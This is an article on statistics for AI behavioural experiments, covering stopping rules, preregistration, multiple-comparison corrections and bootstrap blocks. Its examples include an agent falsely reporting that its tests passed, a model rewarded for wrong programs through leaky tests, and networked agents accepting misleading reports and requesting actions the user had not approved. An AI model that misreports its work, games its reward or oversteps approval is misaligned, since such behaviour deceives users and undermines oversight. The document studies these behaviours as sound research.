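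The stopping rule matters even if every interval is correct on its own. Suppose the deadline sentence has no effect, and the experimenter computes a 95% interval after 60 tasks. Whenever the interval includes zero, the experimenter adds 60 more tasks and recomputes it, up to a total of 300. The chance that at least one of the five intervals excludes zero is about 14%.

Rerunning only the failed trials can distort a result more. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested software that briefly takes over a simulated robot arm when it stalls. On a hammering task, the arm succeeded in 54.0% of episodes without help. When all the episodes were repeated, still without help, the arm succeeded in 43.2% of those it had first failed. Rerunning only the failures and counting the second attempt would therefore raise the success rate by 0.46 × 43.2, or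 about 20 percentage points, without any intervention.

Naboulsi specified in advance the unit of analysis and the regression model that would supply the reported p-value. The unit was the whole answer, not the single citation.

### Why cheap reruns make this pressing

Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that behavioural experiments on language models are cheap to run and also leave researchers many choices. Trying another version takes seconds and costs pennies, and researchers can leave the versions that failed out of the published paper. In research with human participants, recruitment and payment limit how many versions anyone can try. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are also cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave fewer choices open.

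*The Certainty Bound* (2026) models a researcher who tries one specification after another and publishes only a significant result. As the number of specifications grows, the chance of a false positive approaches 100%. It rises more slowly when the researcher reanalyses the same data than when they run independent experiments, because results from the same data are correlated.

Vaccaro illustrates the range of possible results with anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different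 families that all showed human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check.

The demonstration shows that selective reporting could support opposite conclusions about whether language models anchor. Part of that range reflects real differences between models and questions, so the demonstration doesn't measure how often a search finds an effect where none exists.

Vaccaro proposes a template in which researchers record exact model versions, verbatim prompts, token and retry limits, rules for refusals and the prompt of any judge model. They also record the pilot history, including how many prompts they tried. An experimenter may legitimately test 15 versions of the deadline sentence before choosing one, but readers need to know this because the chosen version may be the one that happened to work. If the plan covers several prompts or models, the researcher lists them all beforehand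 and reports every result.

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Another objection is that published code is enough, since anyone can rerun the experiment. Vaccaro replies that the code reproduces only the final version, not the abandoned ones. An independent rerun on new tasks would be better evidence than any registered plan, but readers can't count on someone doing one.

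A researcher can also explore first and register only what worked. The time stamp is then weak evidence unless the final test uses new tasks. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) used the commit history of its authors' own repository as its record, and one hypothesis was added only minutes before the analysis ran. The paper therefore calls that hypothesis preregistered only in a weak sense and otherwise exploratory.

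### Correcting for several verdicts

An experimenter who tests ten prompt sentences that have no effect, each in an independent experiment, has about a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) describes methods that limit the probability of at least one false positive, called the familywise error rate. The plan should list which verdicts form the family. The report can include results outside the plan if it labels them as exploratory.

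The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among the verdicts. For *m* verdicts, each tail of the interval contains 0.025/m of the replicates instead of 0.025. If the verdict on the deadline sentence were one of ten, its interval would run from the 0.25th to the 99.75th percentile, which would widen it from [6.7, 33.3] to [1.7, 38.3] points. If it were one of two, the interval would be [5.0, 35.0]. The effect would then fail the strict rule with a minimum of 5 points, because the lower limit would equal the minimum and the rule requires it to be higher.

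Percentiles further into the tail rest on fewer replicates:

| Verdicts in family | Share in each tail | Expected replicates beyond each limit, of 10,000 | Of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 250 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 25 | 125 |

A count of 25 varies by about 5, or 20%, from one bootstrap to the next. For a smooth distribution with the deadline example's standard error, the Monte Carlo error of a limit at *m* = 10 is 0.42 points with 10,000 replicates. With 50,000 it falls to 0.19 points, close to the 0.18 points for an uncorrected limit with 10,000.

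Holm's method can reject more hypotheses than Bonferroni with the same familywise error rate. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/m, the second with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose the experimenter tests three sentences:

| Sentence | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 0.8% | 1.67% | 1.67% |
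| Tight budget | 2.0% | 1.67% | 2.5% |
| Senior reader | 4.0% | 1.67% | 5% |

All three effects are significant under Holm, but only the first is under Bonferroni. However, Holm doesn't directly produce matching intervals. A Bonferroni interval for the budget sentence would include zero even though Holm had rejected zero. Compatible intervals exist, but Brannath, Kluge and Scharpenberg (2024), in *Informative Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Graphical Test Procedures*, explain that they are often uninformative. Unless Holm rejects every hypothesis in the family, the interval for each rejected one starts at the boundary of the hypothesis, here zero, however large the estimate. An experimenter couldn't use that limit to tell whether the effect exceeds a minimum of 10 points. Brannath and colleagues developed a compromise and quote draft European Medicines Agency guidance that recommends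 Bonferroni intervals for their simplicity.

Bonferroni therefore suits a verdict that depends on an interval. An experimenter who wants Holm's extra power can apply Holm to one-sided p-values from tests against the minimum relevant effect, starting at a threshold of 2.5%/m, and report the Bonferroni intervals separately. The gain may be small. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), a study of rules for suppressing false alarms in intensive care, Holm admitted more rules than Bonferroni in 108 of 432 cases but changed none of the feasibility verdicts.

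When several comparisons use the same tasks, their errors are often correlated, which makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. *Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings (with the hdm package for R)* (2018) describes the Romano–Wolf method, which uses the bootstrap to account for this correlation. In each resample, the analyst records the largest standardized deviation among all the comparisons. The 95th percentile of these maxima becomes the standard-error multiplier for every interval. For ten independent comparisons the multiplier would be 2.80, almost the same as Bonferroni's 2.81, so the method helps only when the comparisons are correlated.

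Sheng and colleagues' software raised success on the hammering task by 13.5 points, with an interval from 9.4 to 17.7, and had no detectable effect on three other tasks. They made no correction, but expected that with one the hammering effect and the null verdicts would stand, several marginal results from their component tests would lose significance, and the equivalence verdicts would be at risk.

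A rough calculation from their published intervals supports this. With a Bonferroni correction for four tasks, the hammering interval would be about 8 to 19 points. The component tests changed one part of the system at a time and produced eight pooled verdicts. Correcting for all eight as one family would overturn one of the two "worse" verdicts and three of the six equivalence verdicts, and a fourth equivalence verdict would be too close to call. A statement like theirs is useful, but adjusted intervals would have let readers check it directly.

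### A plan with a replication partition

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) studied harnesses, meaning the prompts, token limits, retry rules and answer-reading software around an unchanged model. An automatic search had appeared to improve a small model trained on ageing research. Xu and Chen asked whether switching off the model's written reasoning would do as well. They divided the questions into partitions for search (40%), replication (20%) and testing (40%), and fixed the plan before running any model on the replication or test questions.

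The first of their four studies had 47 primary verdicts in four families, with a margin of 5 points:

| Claim | Rule for a positive verdict | Verdicts | Interval level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from switching off reasoning come mostly from answers that were previously unreadable | Lower limit of the gain above 0, and lower limit of a statistic for "more than 80%" above 0 | 9 | 99.44% |
| Switching off reasoning is not meaningfully worse than a more complex harness | Lower limit of the difference above −5 points | 13 | 99.62% |
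| Capping the reasoning separately, with room left for the answer, reduces cut-off answers and increases readable ones | Both lower limits above 5 points | 9 | 99.44% |
| A known defect distorts the replication check as much as the original result | Both distortions beyond 5 points in the same direction, and their difference within ±5 | 16 | 99.69% |

Each interval used 50,000 bootstrap replicates, with about 78 beyond each limit in the largest family. For the ageing questions, the bootstrap resampled 789 groups of study participants instead of the 3,942 test rows. Because Xu and Chen corrected for multiple comparisons only within each family, the chance of a false positive somewhere in the study could still approach 20%.

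For the third claim, the separate cap reduced cut-off answers on one benchmark by 6.0 points, with an adjusted interval from 3.8 to 8.5. The estimate exceeded the 5-point minimum and the interval excluded zero, but the verdict under the strict rule was inconclusive.

Xu and Chen called a test verdict replicated if the replication partition gave the same verdict, not replicated if it gave the opposite one, and inconclusive otherwise. For the first three claims, 30 of 31 verdicts replicated and one was inconclusive. Replication guards against a lucky set of questions but not against faulty software, since the same program processes both partitions. When Xu and Chen deliberately introduced defects, such as showing the model the correct answer, the distortion reappeared in the replication partition in 9 of 20 evaluable cases across two studies. In seven of those nine, the design determined the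 size of the distortion, so they add little evidence.

### When the study departs from the plan

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) reports amendments to its plan separately from later deviations. It added two models and changed the main predictor in time-stamped amendments before any confirmatory data existed. It separately disclosed that the analysis had grouped items by category instead of by the registered score. Readers can put more trust in the amendments, because the results could not have influenced them.

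In their fourth study, Xu and Chen planned to publish digital fingerprints of all requests before the first replication run. The software saved every request before sending it, but nobody published the fingerprints. Under their rules, any deviation from the plan made all the results descriptive. They acknowledged the deviation only after a review of the finished analysis, and then withdrew the positive labels from five of 12 claims. None of the 8,426 numbers in the analysis changed. Following the rule was honest, but the rule treated a clerical omission like a changed outcome. A better plan would state which deviations make a claim lose its confirmatory status.

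### A model report

For the deadline example, with 60 unrelated tasks and one planned verdict, the results table would be:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| False reports with the deadline sentence | 27 of 60 runs (45%) |
| False reports with the neutral sentence | 15 of 60 runs (25%) |
| Discordant pairs | 15 with a false report only in the deadline run, 3 only in the control run |
| Blocks | 60 tasks, one matched pair each |
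| Missing runs | None |
| Risk difference | +20.0 points |
| 95% percentile interval | 6.7 to 33.3 points (100,000 replicates, seed 1) |
| Minimum relevant effect | 10 points, fixed in advance |
| Verdict under the strict rule | Increase shown, relevance open |

Two sentences are enough for the text:

> The agent ran once per arm on each of 60 coding tasks. It falsely claimed that its tests had passed in 27 runs with the deadline sentence and 15 with a neutral sentence. The false claim appeared only in the deadline run for 15 tasks and only in the neutral run for 3. The risk difference was +20.0 percentage points (95% paired-block bootstrap interval 6.7 to 33.3, 60 blocks). This result shows an increase but does not establish that the increase exceeds the preregistered minimum of 10 points.

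If the tasks came from 12 families, the report would give 12 blocks and the wider interval. A poor report of the same data might read:

> Across 120 runs, deadline pressure made the agent 80% more likely to lie about its tests (p = 0.003), an effect twice our 10-point threshold.

Every number in it is correct, but "120 runs" leaves out the 60 blocks and "80% more likely" leaves out the control risk of 25%. The p-value comes from the bootstrap, while the exact test gives 0.008. "Lie" implies an intention that the experiment did not measure, and "deadline pressure" suggests a general cause when the experiment tested only one sentence. Comparing only the estimate with the threshold also omits the fact that the interval starts below the threshold.

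Even if the report also gave the rates of 45% and 25%, a reader could not reconstruct the interval. The same rates could come from 12 discordant pairs in one direction and none in the other, or from 27 in one direction and 15 in the other. The standard-error formula gives an interval of about 10 to 30 points in the first case and about −1 to 41 points in the second.

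## Three published tests followed from design to verdict

The deadline example has one outcome, one kind of block and one planned verdict. Three studies from 2026 applied the same steps to more complicated data from pairs of trained models, a mix of safety benchmarks, and networks of agents that exchange reports.

### Faulty tests in a training reward

Developers often train a coding model by running tests on the programs it writes and rewarding it for those that pass. Weak tests accept some wrong programs, and because the tests stay the same, they accept those programs every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined whether rewarding a model for such programs makes it worse at programming.

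Both arms trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on the same 250 programming tasks for 400 steps. In the leaky arm, the reward came from the MBPP benchmark's original tests, about three per task. In the hardened arm, it came from an extended set with about 105 other tests per task. Zhang trained both arms with each of five random seeds, which gave five matched pairs of models. Each model then wrote eight programs for each of 292 new tasks, and extended tests scored all the programs.

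The outcome was the hardened arm's pass rate minus the leaky arm's. Zhang was concerned only with whether weak tests lowered the pass rate, and so used a non-inferiority test. The margin was set at 1.5 percentage points before any pilot data, and the test would pass if the upper limit of a 90% interval was below it. The difference was 0.20 points, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.74, so the test passed. The leaky arm had earned 8.37 points more reward during training, so the weak tests mainly distorted the measurement of progress.

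Zhang computed the interval in six ways:

| Method | How it finds the limits | 90% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | Percentiles of the replicates | −0.420 to 0.745 |
| Basic | Percentile interval reflected about the estimate | −0.351 to 0.813 |
| BCa | Percentiles adjusted for bias and skew | −0.437 to 0.702 |
| Hierarchical | Percentiles of replicates that draw both seeds and tasks | −0.488 to 0.873 |
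| Seed t | Standard error of the five seed gaps, with a t multiplier | −0.606 to 1.000 |
| Sign-flip | All gaps that a sign-flip test over seeds would not reject | −0.728 to 1.070 |

The seed is the unit of inference, so the sample size is five. With five normally distributed seed gaps, a percentile bound that should hold in 95% of experiments holds in only about 89%. The t interval corrects this shortfall. In the sign-flip test, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 3.1%, reached only when all five gaps lie on the same side of the value being tested. The exact sign-flip interval therefore runs from the smallest seed gap to the largest. The t and sign-flip intervals give the safest upper bounds, 1.00 and 1.07, both below 1.5.

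Seeds and tasks are crossed, because all ten models worked on the same 292 tasks. An interval based only on seeds describes how the result would vary if someone trained new models and tested them on the same tasks. The hierarchical bootstrap also draws tasks, and its interval is 17% wider than the percentile interval. Each replicate has to apply the same draw of tasks to all its seeds, because drawing tasks separately for each seed would treat a task with a gap in every seed as several unrelated tasks. None of the six methods accounts for both new tasks and the small number of seeds, but widening the t interval by 17% would raise its upper bound only to about 1.1.

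The choice between resampling seeds and resampling tasks matters much more for another result. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Of these, 47.6% were really wrong, while the others failed for reasons such as defects in the extended tests. Resampling tasks gives a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The shares for the five seeds lie between 45.7% and 49.7%, so a t interval over seeds would run only from about 45.8% to 49.3%. Training more models on the same tasks would probably give nearly the same share, but using a different set of tasks might not.

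The margin is wide relative to the gain from training. Both arms improved on the untrained model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the 128 held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on the other 164, or about 2 points overall. A loss of just under 1.5 points would therefore count as irrelevant even though it would remove around three quarters of the gain. A margin that preserved half of the gain, as is customary in drug trials, would be about 1 point. Four of the six upper bounds are below 1 point, the t bound is level with it, and the sign-flip bound is above it.

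One of Zhang's rules is that no conclusion may depend on whether a single number crosses a single threshold. A registered test still ends in a pass or a fail, so in practice the rule means publishing the margin, the full interval and the results of all six methods. Readers can then see that the verdict is secure at 1.5 points but could easily change at 1 point.

A second registered condition for a "benign" verdict required the share of rewards going to programs that fail the extended tests to stay flat during training. In a repetition with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the share fell. The fall was reassuring, but it broke the condition, so the registered verdict became "mixed". A condition that ruled out only a rise would have avoided this.

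An earlier check in the plan had a similar flaw. Before training began, Zhang required a sample of the labels for wrong programs to pass a review, and the review overturned 6 of the 20 labels. Figures in the signed plan already implied that the check had only about a 1% chance of passing. Zhang then ruled that any later check must have at least an 80% chance of passing when the labelling method is sound.

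Weak tests may still have an effect despite this verdict, because with five seeds the design cannot reliably detect true gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. The average may also hide losses on some tasks. On 47 held-out tasks where the weak tests had accepted wrong programs from the untrained model, the gap was 1.60 points, with an interval from 0.37 to 2.82. Zhang found this after seeing the data, and correcting for 106 possible ways of choosing the tasks gave p-values from 9% to 39%. The same comparison in DeepSeek-Coder gave a gap of −1.39 points.

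The result also does not extend to every model and benchmark. The overall test passed for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.2 1B under all six methods, but for Llama the upper bound on held-out MBPP tasks alone was above the margin. All three models are small. Training runs of 800 steps on DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, with three seeds per arm, showed no growth in the share of task attempts where every rewarded program was wrong. But the Llama test had a roughly 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

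### Software wrapped around a model

Safety benchmarks usually test a model directly, but many products run the model inside a scaffold, a program that calls it several times and combines the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much three scaffolds change six models' safety scores. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, processes each part in a separate call and merges the answers.

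The control arm was a direct call. The study used 2,617 cases from benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion) and refusal. Six models answered every case in all four arms, giving 62,808 responses. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, including 2,000 on sycophancy that came from a different Gemini model, and analysed 60,112.

Each response scored 1 if it was safe and 0 if not, so a negative risk difference means a loss of safety. Each block was one case with all its responses from every model and arm, and the bootstrap used 2,000 replicates. Gringras preregistered an equivalence margin of ±2 points and explains the choice in an appendix. A margin for the combined score is hard to derive from harm, because an unsafe response can be a biased answer, a false statement, flattery or the refusal of a harmless request, and these do different amounts of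 harm.

Direct calls scored 75.9%. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the score by 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. The first two effects are statistically significant, but their 90% intervals lie within the margin, so both decreases are too small to matter on this scale. The 95% interval for map-reduce runs from −8.1 to −6.4, entirely below −2, so this decrease is relevant under the strict rule.

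These verdicts hold for new cases of the same kind given to these six models. The models differed greatly. Map-reduce lowered the score by 15.5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 15.1 for DeepSeek V3.2, but raised it by 0.9 for Llama 4 and by 0.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. For a claim about models in general, the model would be the block. Intervals calculated from the six published differences, with equal weight for each model, are much wider:

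| Scaffold | Level | Cases as blocks (points) | Models as blocks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 90% | −1.19 to −0.30 | −2.4 to +0.9 |
| Multi-agent | 90% | −1.37 to −0.28 | −3.2 to +1.6 |
| Map-reduce | 95% | −8.1 to −6.4 | −14.6 to +0.6 |

With models as blocks, neither of the first two scaffolds is equivalent to a direct call, and the map-reduce interval includes zero. The last column is only a rough guide because it is based on six popular models, but it shows that 60,112 responses provide little evidence about a seventh model.

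The small average for the multi-agent scaffold also combines large effects in opposite directions. The scaffold raised truthfulness by 4.1 points and resistance to sycophancy by 2.1, but it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions whose text contains the answer. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark were equivalent to a direct call within 2 points. A developer whose product resembles one of the benchmarks should therefore use the result for that benchmark instead of the average.

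Part of the map-reduce loss came from the way the scaffold handled multiple-choice questions. The calls that worked on parts of a question rarely received the answer options. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, text resembling answer options appeared in 75 of the original questions, but in no more than 5 of the inputs at any of the three worker positions. Gringras therefore tested a version that gave the options to every call, using 200 bias and truthfulness questions and five models:

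| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. The shares for some individual models are very uncertain, and the interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%. The remaining 40% does not measure a true decline in safety, because the new version also changed the instructions to each call and may have left other problems in place. Gringras concludes that the comparison cannot show how much of the 7.3 points is due to format and how much is due to reasoning.

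Gringras was less cautious on an earlier project page, attributing 40–89% of the loss to disrupted question format "rather than genuine alignment failure". The page also gave a reliability of 0.00 for the models' safety rankings across benchmarks, where 1 would mean that the benchmarks agreed. The October revision gives 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. The data are therefore compatible with both useless and very good rankings, an uncertainty that the single figure of 0.00 did not show.

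Format can change scores without any scaffold. Gringras gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The safe rate was higher on the open-ended versions by 19.6 points for sycophancy, 5.7 for truthfulness and 4.8 for bias. A program scored the multiple-choice answers against a key, while another model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences include any effect of the scoring method. For a set of factual questions, the difference was −1.0 points, but the set had only ten items, so the interval, from −16 to +15, is too wide to show equivalence.

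Two measurement problems affect the small effects more than the large one. A configuration error limited scaffolded runs to 1,024 output tokens per call instead of the registered 2,048. For Gemini, 3.4% of multiple-choice answers under ReAct were unreadable, compared with 1.0% of direct answers. Gemini loses 1.6 points under ReAct if unreadable answers are counted as unsafe, but gains 0.6 if they are excluded. Gringras also used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, to build the test software. Excluding that model, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points, still well beyond the margin.

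### Misleading reports in a network of agents

If one source makes a false claim and several services repeat it, an AI agent may mistake the repetition for independent evidence. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) studies this problem and ways to correct it. Twelve agents running on Qwen3-4B researched, checked and published short briefs about events or supplies. A separate agent wrote misleading reports that presented false claims as verified.

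A block was one combination of random seed and task. The test of repeated claims had 60 blocks and the other tests had 30, with all arms present in each block. Agents in a network read one another's reports, so Boots resampled whole blocks, 4,000 times for each interval. The p-values came from 4,000 random sign flips, with Holm's correction for eight planned comparisons:

| Change from reference to intervention | Outcome | Blocks | Rates | Difference and 95% interval (points) | Adjusted p |
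|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several publishers repeat a false claim, instead of one | Verified without support | 60 | 75.0% → 78.3% | +3.3 [0.0, 8.3] | 1.000 |
| Several publishers repeat a true claim, instead of one | Verified without support | 60 | 0% → 0% | 0.0 [0.0, 0.0] | 1.000 |
| Agents can also publish reports openly | Agents breaking an evidence or permission rule | 30 | 40.0% → 40.0% | 0.0 [0.0, 0.0] | 1.000 |
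| Earlier conversation cleared after a correction | Correct, supported decisions | 30 | 51.7% → 47.5% | −4.2 [−8.3, −0.8] | 0.606 |
| Correction names the reports that reused the source | Decisions still wrong | 30 | 14.4% → 8.1% | −6.4 [−8.9, −4.2] | 0.002 |
| The same, with a reminder about permissions in both arms | Decisions still wrong | 30 | 15.0% → 10.6% | −4.4 [−7.5, −1.7] | 0.059 |
| Reminder added to a plain correction | Decisions still wrong | 30 | 14.4% → 15.0% | +0.6 [−1.1, 2.5] | 1.000 |
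| Reminder added to a correction that names the reports | Decisions still wrong | 30 | 8.1% → 10.6% | +2.5 [0.8, 4.4] | 0.105 |

The first result does not show that agents resist repetition. They accepted the false claim in 45 of 60 blocks with one publisher and in 47 with several. Two discordant blocks in the same direction would produce the interval of exactly 0.0 to 8.3 percentage points. For that split, the score interval, which is more reliable with so few disagreements, runs from −2.9 to 11.4. The agents accepted the false claim every time in both arms on event briefs, so acceptance could increase only in the 30 blocks with supply briefs, where it rose from 50.0% to 56.7%.

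The two zero-width intervals show only that no block differed between arms. With 30 blocks, up to 9.5% of blocks in the population could still differ, at one-sided 95% confidence. Boots makes the same point and adds that the agents could pass reports privately in both arms. Open publication may therefore have added little to what they already received. Of the 90 reports the agents published, 21 contained wrong values marked as verified. These could mislead later readers even though the measured rate did not change.

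For the cleared conversations, the interval excludes zero, but the adjusted p-value is 0.606. Holm's correction multiplied this p-value by 5, so the original value was about 0.12, which is not significant either. The published figures match a pattern in which clearing the conversation reduced correct decisions in four blocks and made no difference in the other 26. A sign-flip test would then give a p-value of 2/2⁴, or 0.125, while the bootstrap interval would still exclude zero. Boots treats the result as unresolved, which is right for evidence from so few blocks.

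In two other rows, the correction does cause the disagreement between the interval and the test. Without it, the p-values for −4.4 and +2.5 would be about 0.8% and 1.8%. The intervals in the table are unadjusted, so a reader who looked only at them would count four effects, but the corrected tests support only one.

That one effect is the benefit of naming the reports that had reused the false source. After a plain correction, 52 of 360 decisions were still wrong, compared with 29 of 360 when the correction named the reports. The same agents received a notice in both arms, and both arms continued from the same saved state of the network. This shared starting point made the comparison precise. Treating the 720 decisions as unrelated would give an interval from about −11 to −2 percentage points, wider than the published one. The shared starting point therefore increased precision by more than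 grouping twelve agents in a block reduced it.

Boots set no minimum relevant effect for this comparison. If the smallest fall that mattered were 5 points, the verdict would be "decrease shown, relevance open", because the interval from −8.9 to −4.2 includes −5, even though the estimated fall is larger than 5 points. A Bonferroni correction for the eight comparisons would widen the interval to roughly −9.7 to −3.1. The 5-point threshold was chosen after the results, so the verdict is an illustration and not a finding of the study.

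The study did have a planned margin of 5 points for another outcome, the share of work that agents completed correctly and safely when nobody had misled them. This share was 75.3% under every kind of correction. Boots could not claim that the corrections were harmless, because the software's bound applied to yes-or-no pairs and each network's outcome is a fraction. A cautious bound can count any difference between two networks as complete disagreement. Even if none of the 30 blocks had differed, that bound would be 9.5 points, and getting it below 5 would take at least 59 blocks with no differences.

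The positive result applies to one small model, two kinds of brief and a single round of corrections. Notices that named the reports were also longer and more specific, so isolating the effect of the names would require a placebo notice of equal length. The corrections also did not fix every kind of error. In every misled network given a correction test, all three coordinating agents still asked to take an action the user had not approved, and only a separate program blocked them.

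### What would change the verdicts

The verdicts respond differently to a change of block, interval or threshold:

| Verdict | Different block | Different interval | Different threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests cause no relevant loss | Holds when tasks are drawn as well as seeds | Holds under all six methods | Depends on the method at 1 point; fails at 0.5 |
| ReAct and multi-agent are equivalent to direct calls | Fails with models as blocks | Holds with 95% intervals | Fails at 1 point |
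| Map-reduce causes a relevant loss | Fails with models as blocks | Would hold with an interval several times wider | Holds for any minimum below 6.4 points |
| Naming reports reduces wrong decisions | Cannot be tested with one model and two kinds of brief | Holds after correction for eight comparisons | Relevance open at 5 points |

The block matters most in Gringras's study, because the scaffolds affected the six models differently. In Zhang's study, the margin matters most, because the six upper bounds differ by less than 0.4 points, while moving the margin from 1.5 to 0.5 would reverse the verdict under every method.

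For Boots, how to read the result for cleared conversations depends on the choice between the bootstrap interval and the sign-flip test, but how to read the main finding about named reports does not. That main finding is the most vulnerable to a change of block. The 30 blocks show that it recurs across seeds for these two kinds of brief, but only experiments with other models and tasks could show whether it recurs elsewhere.
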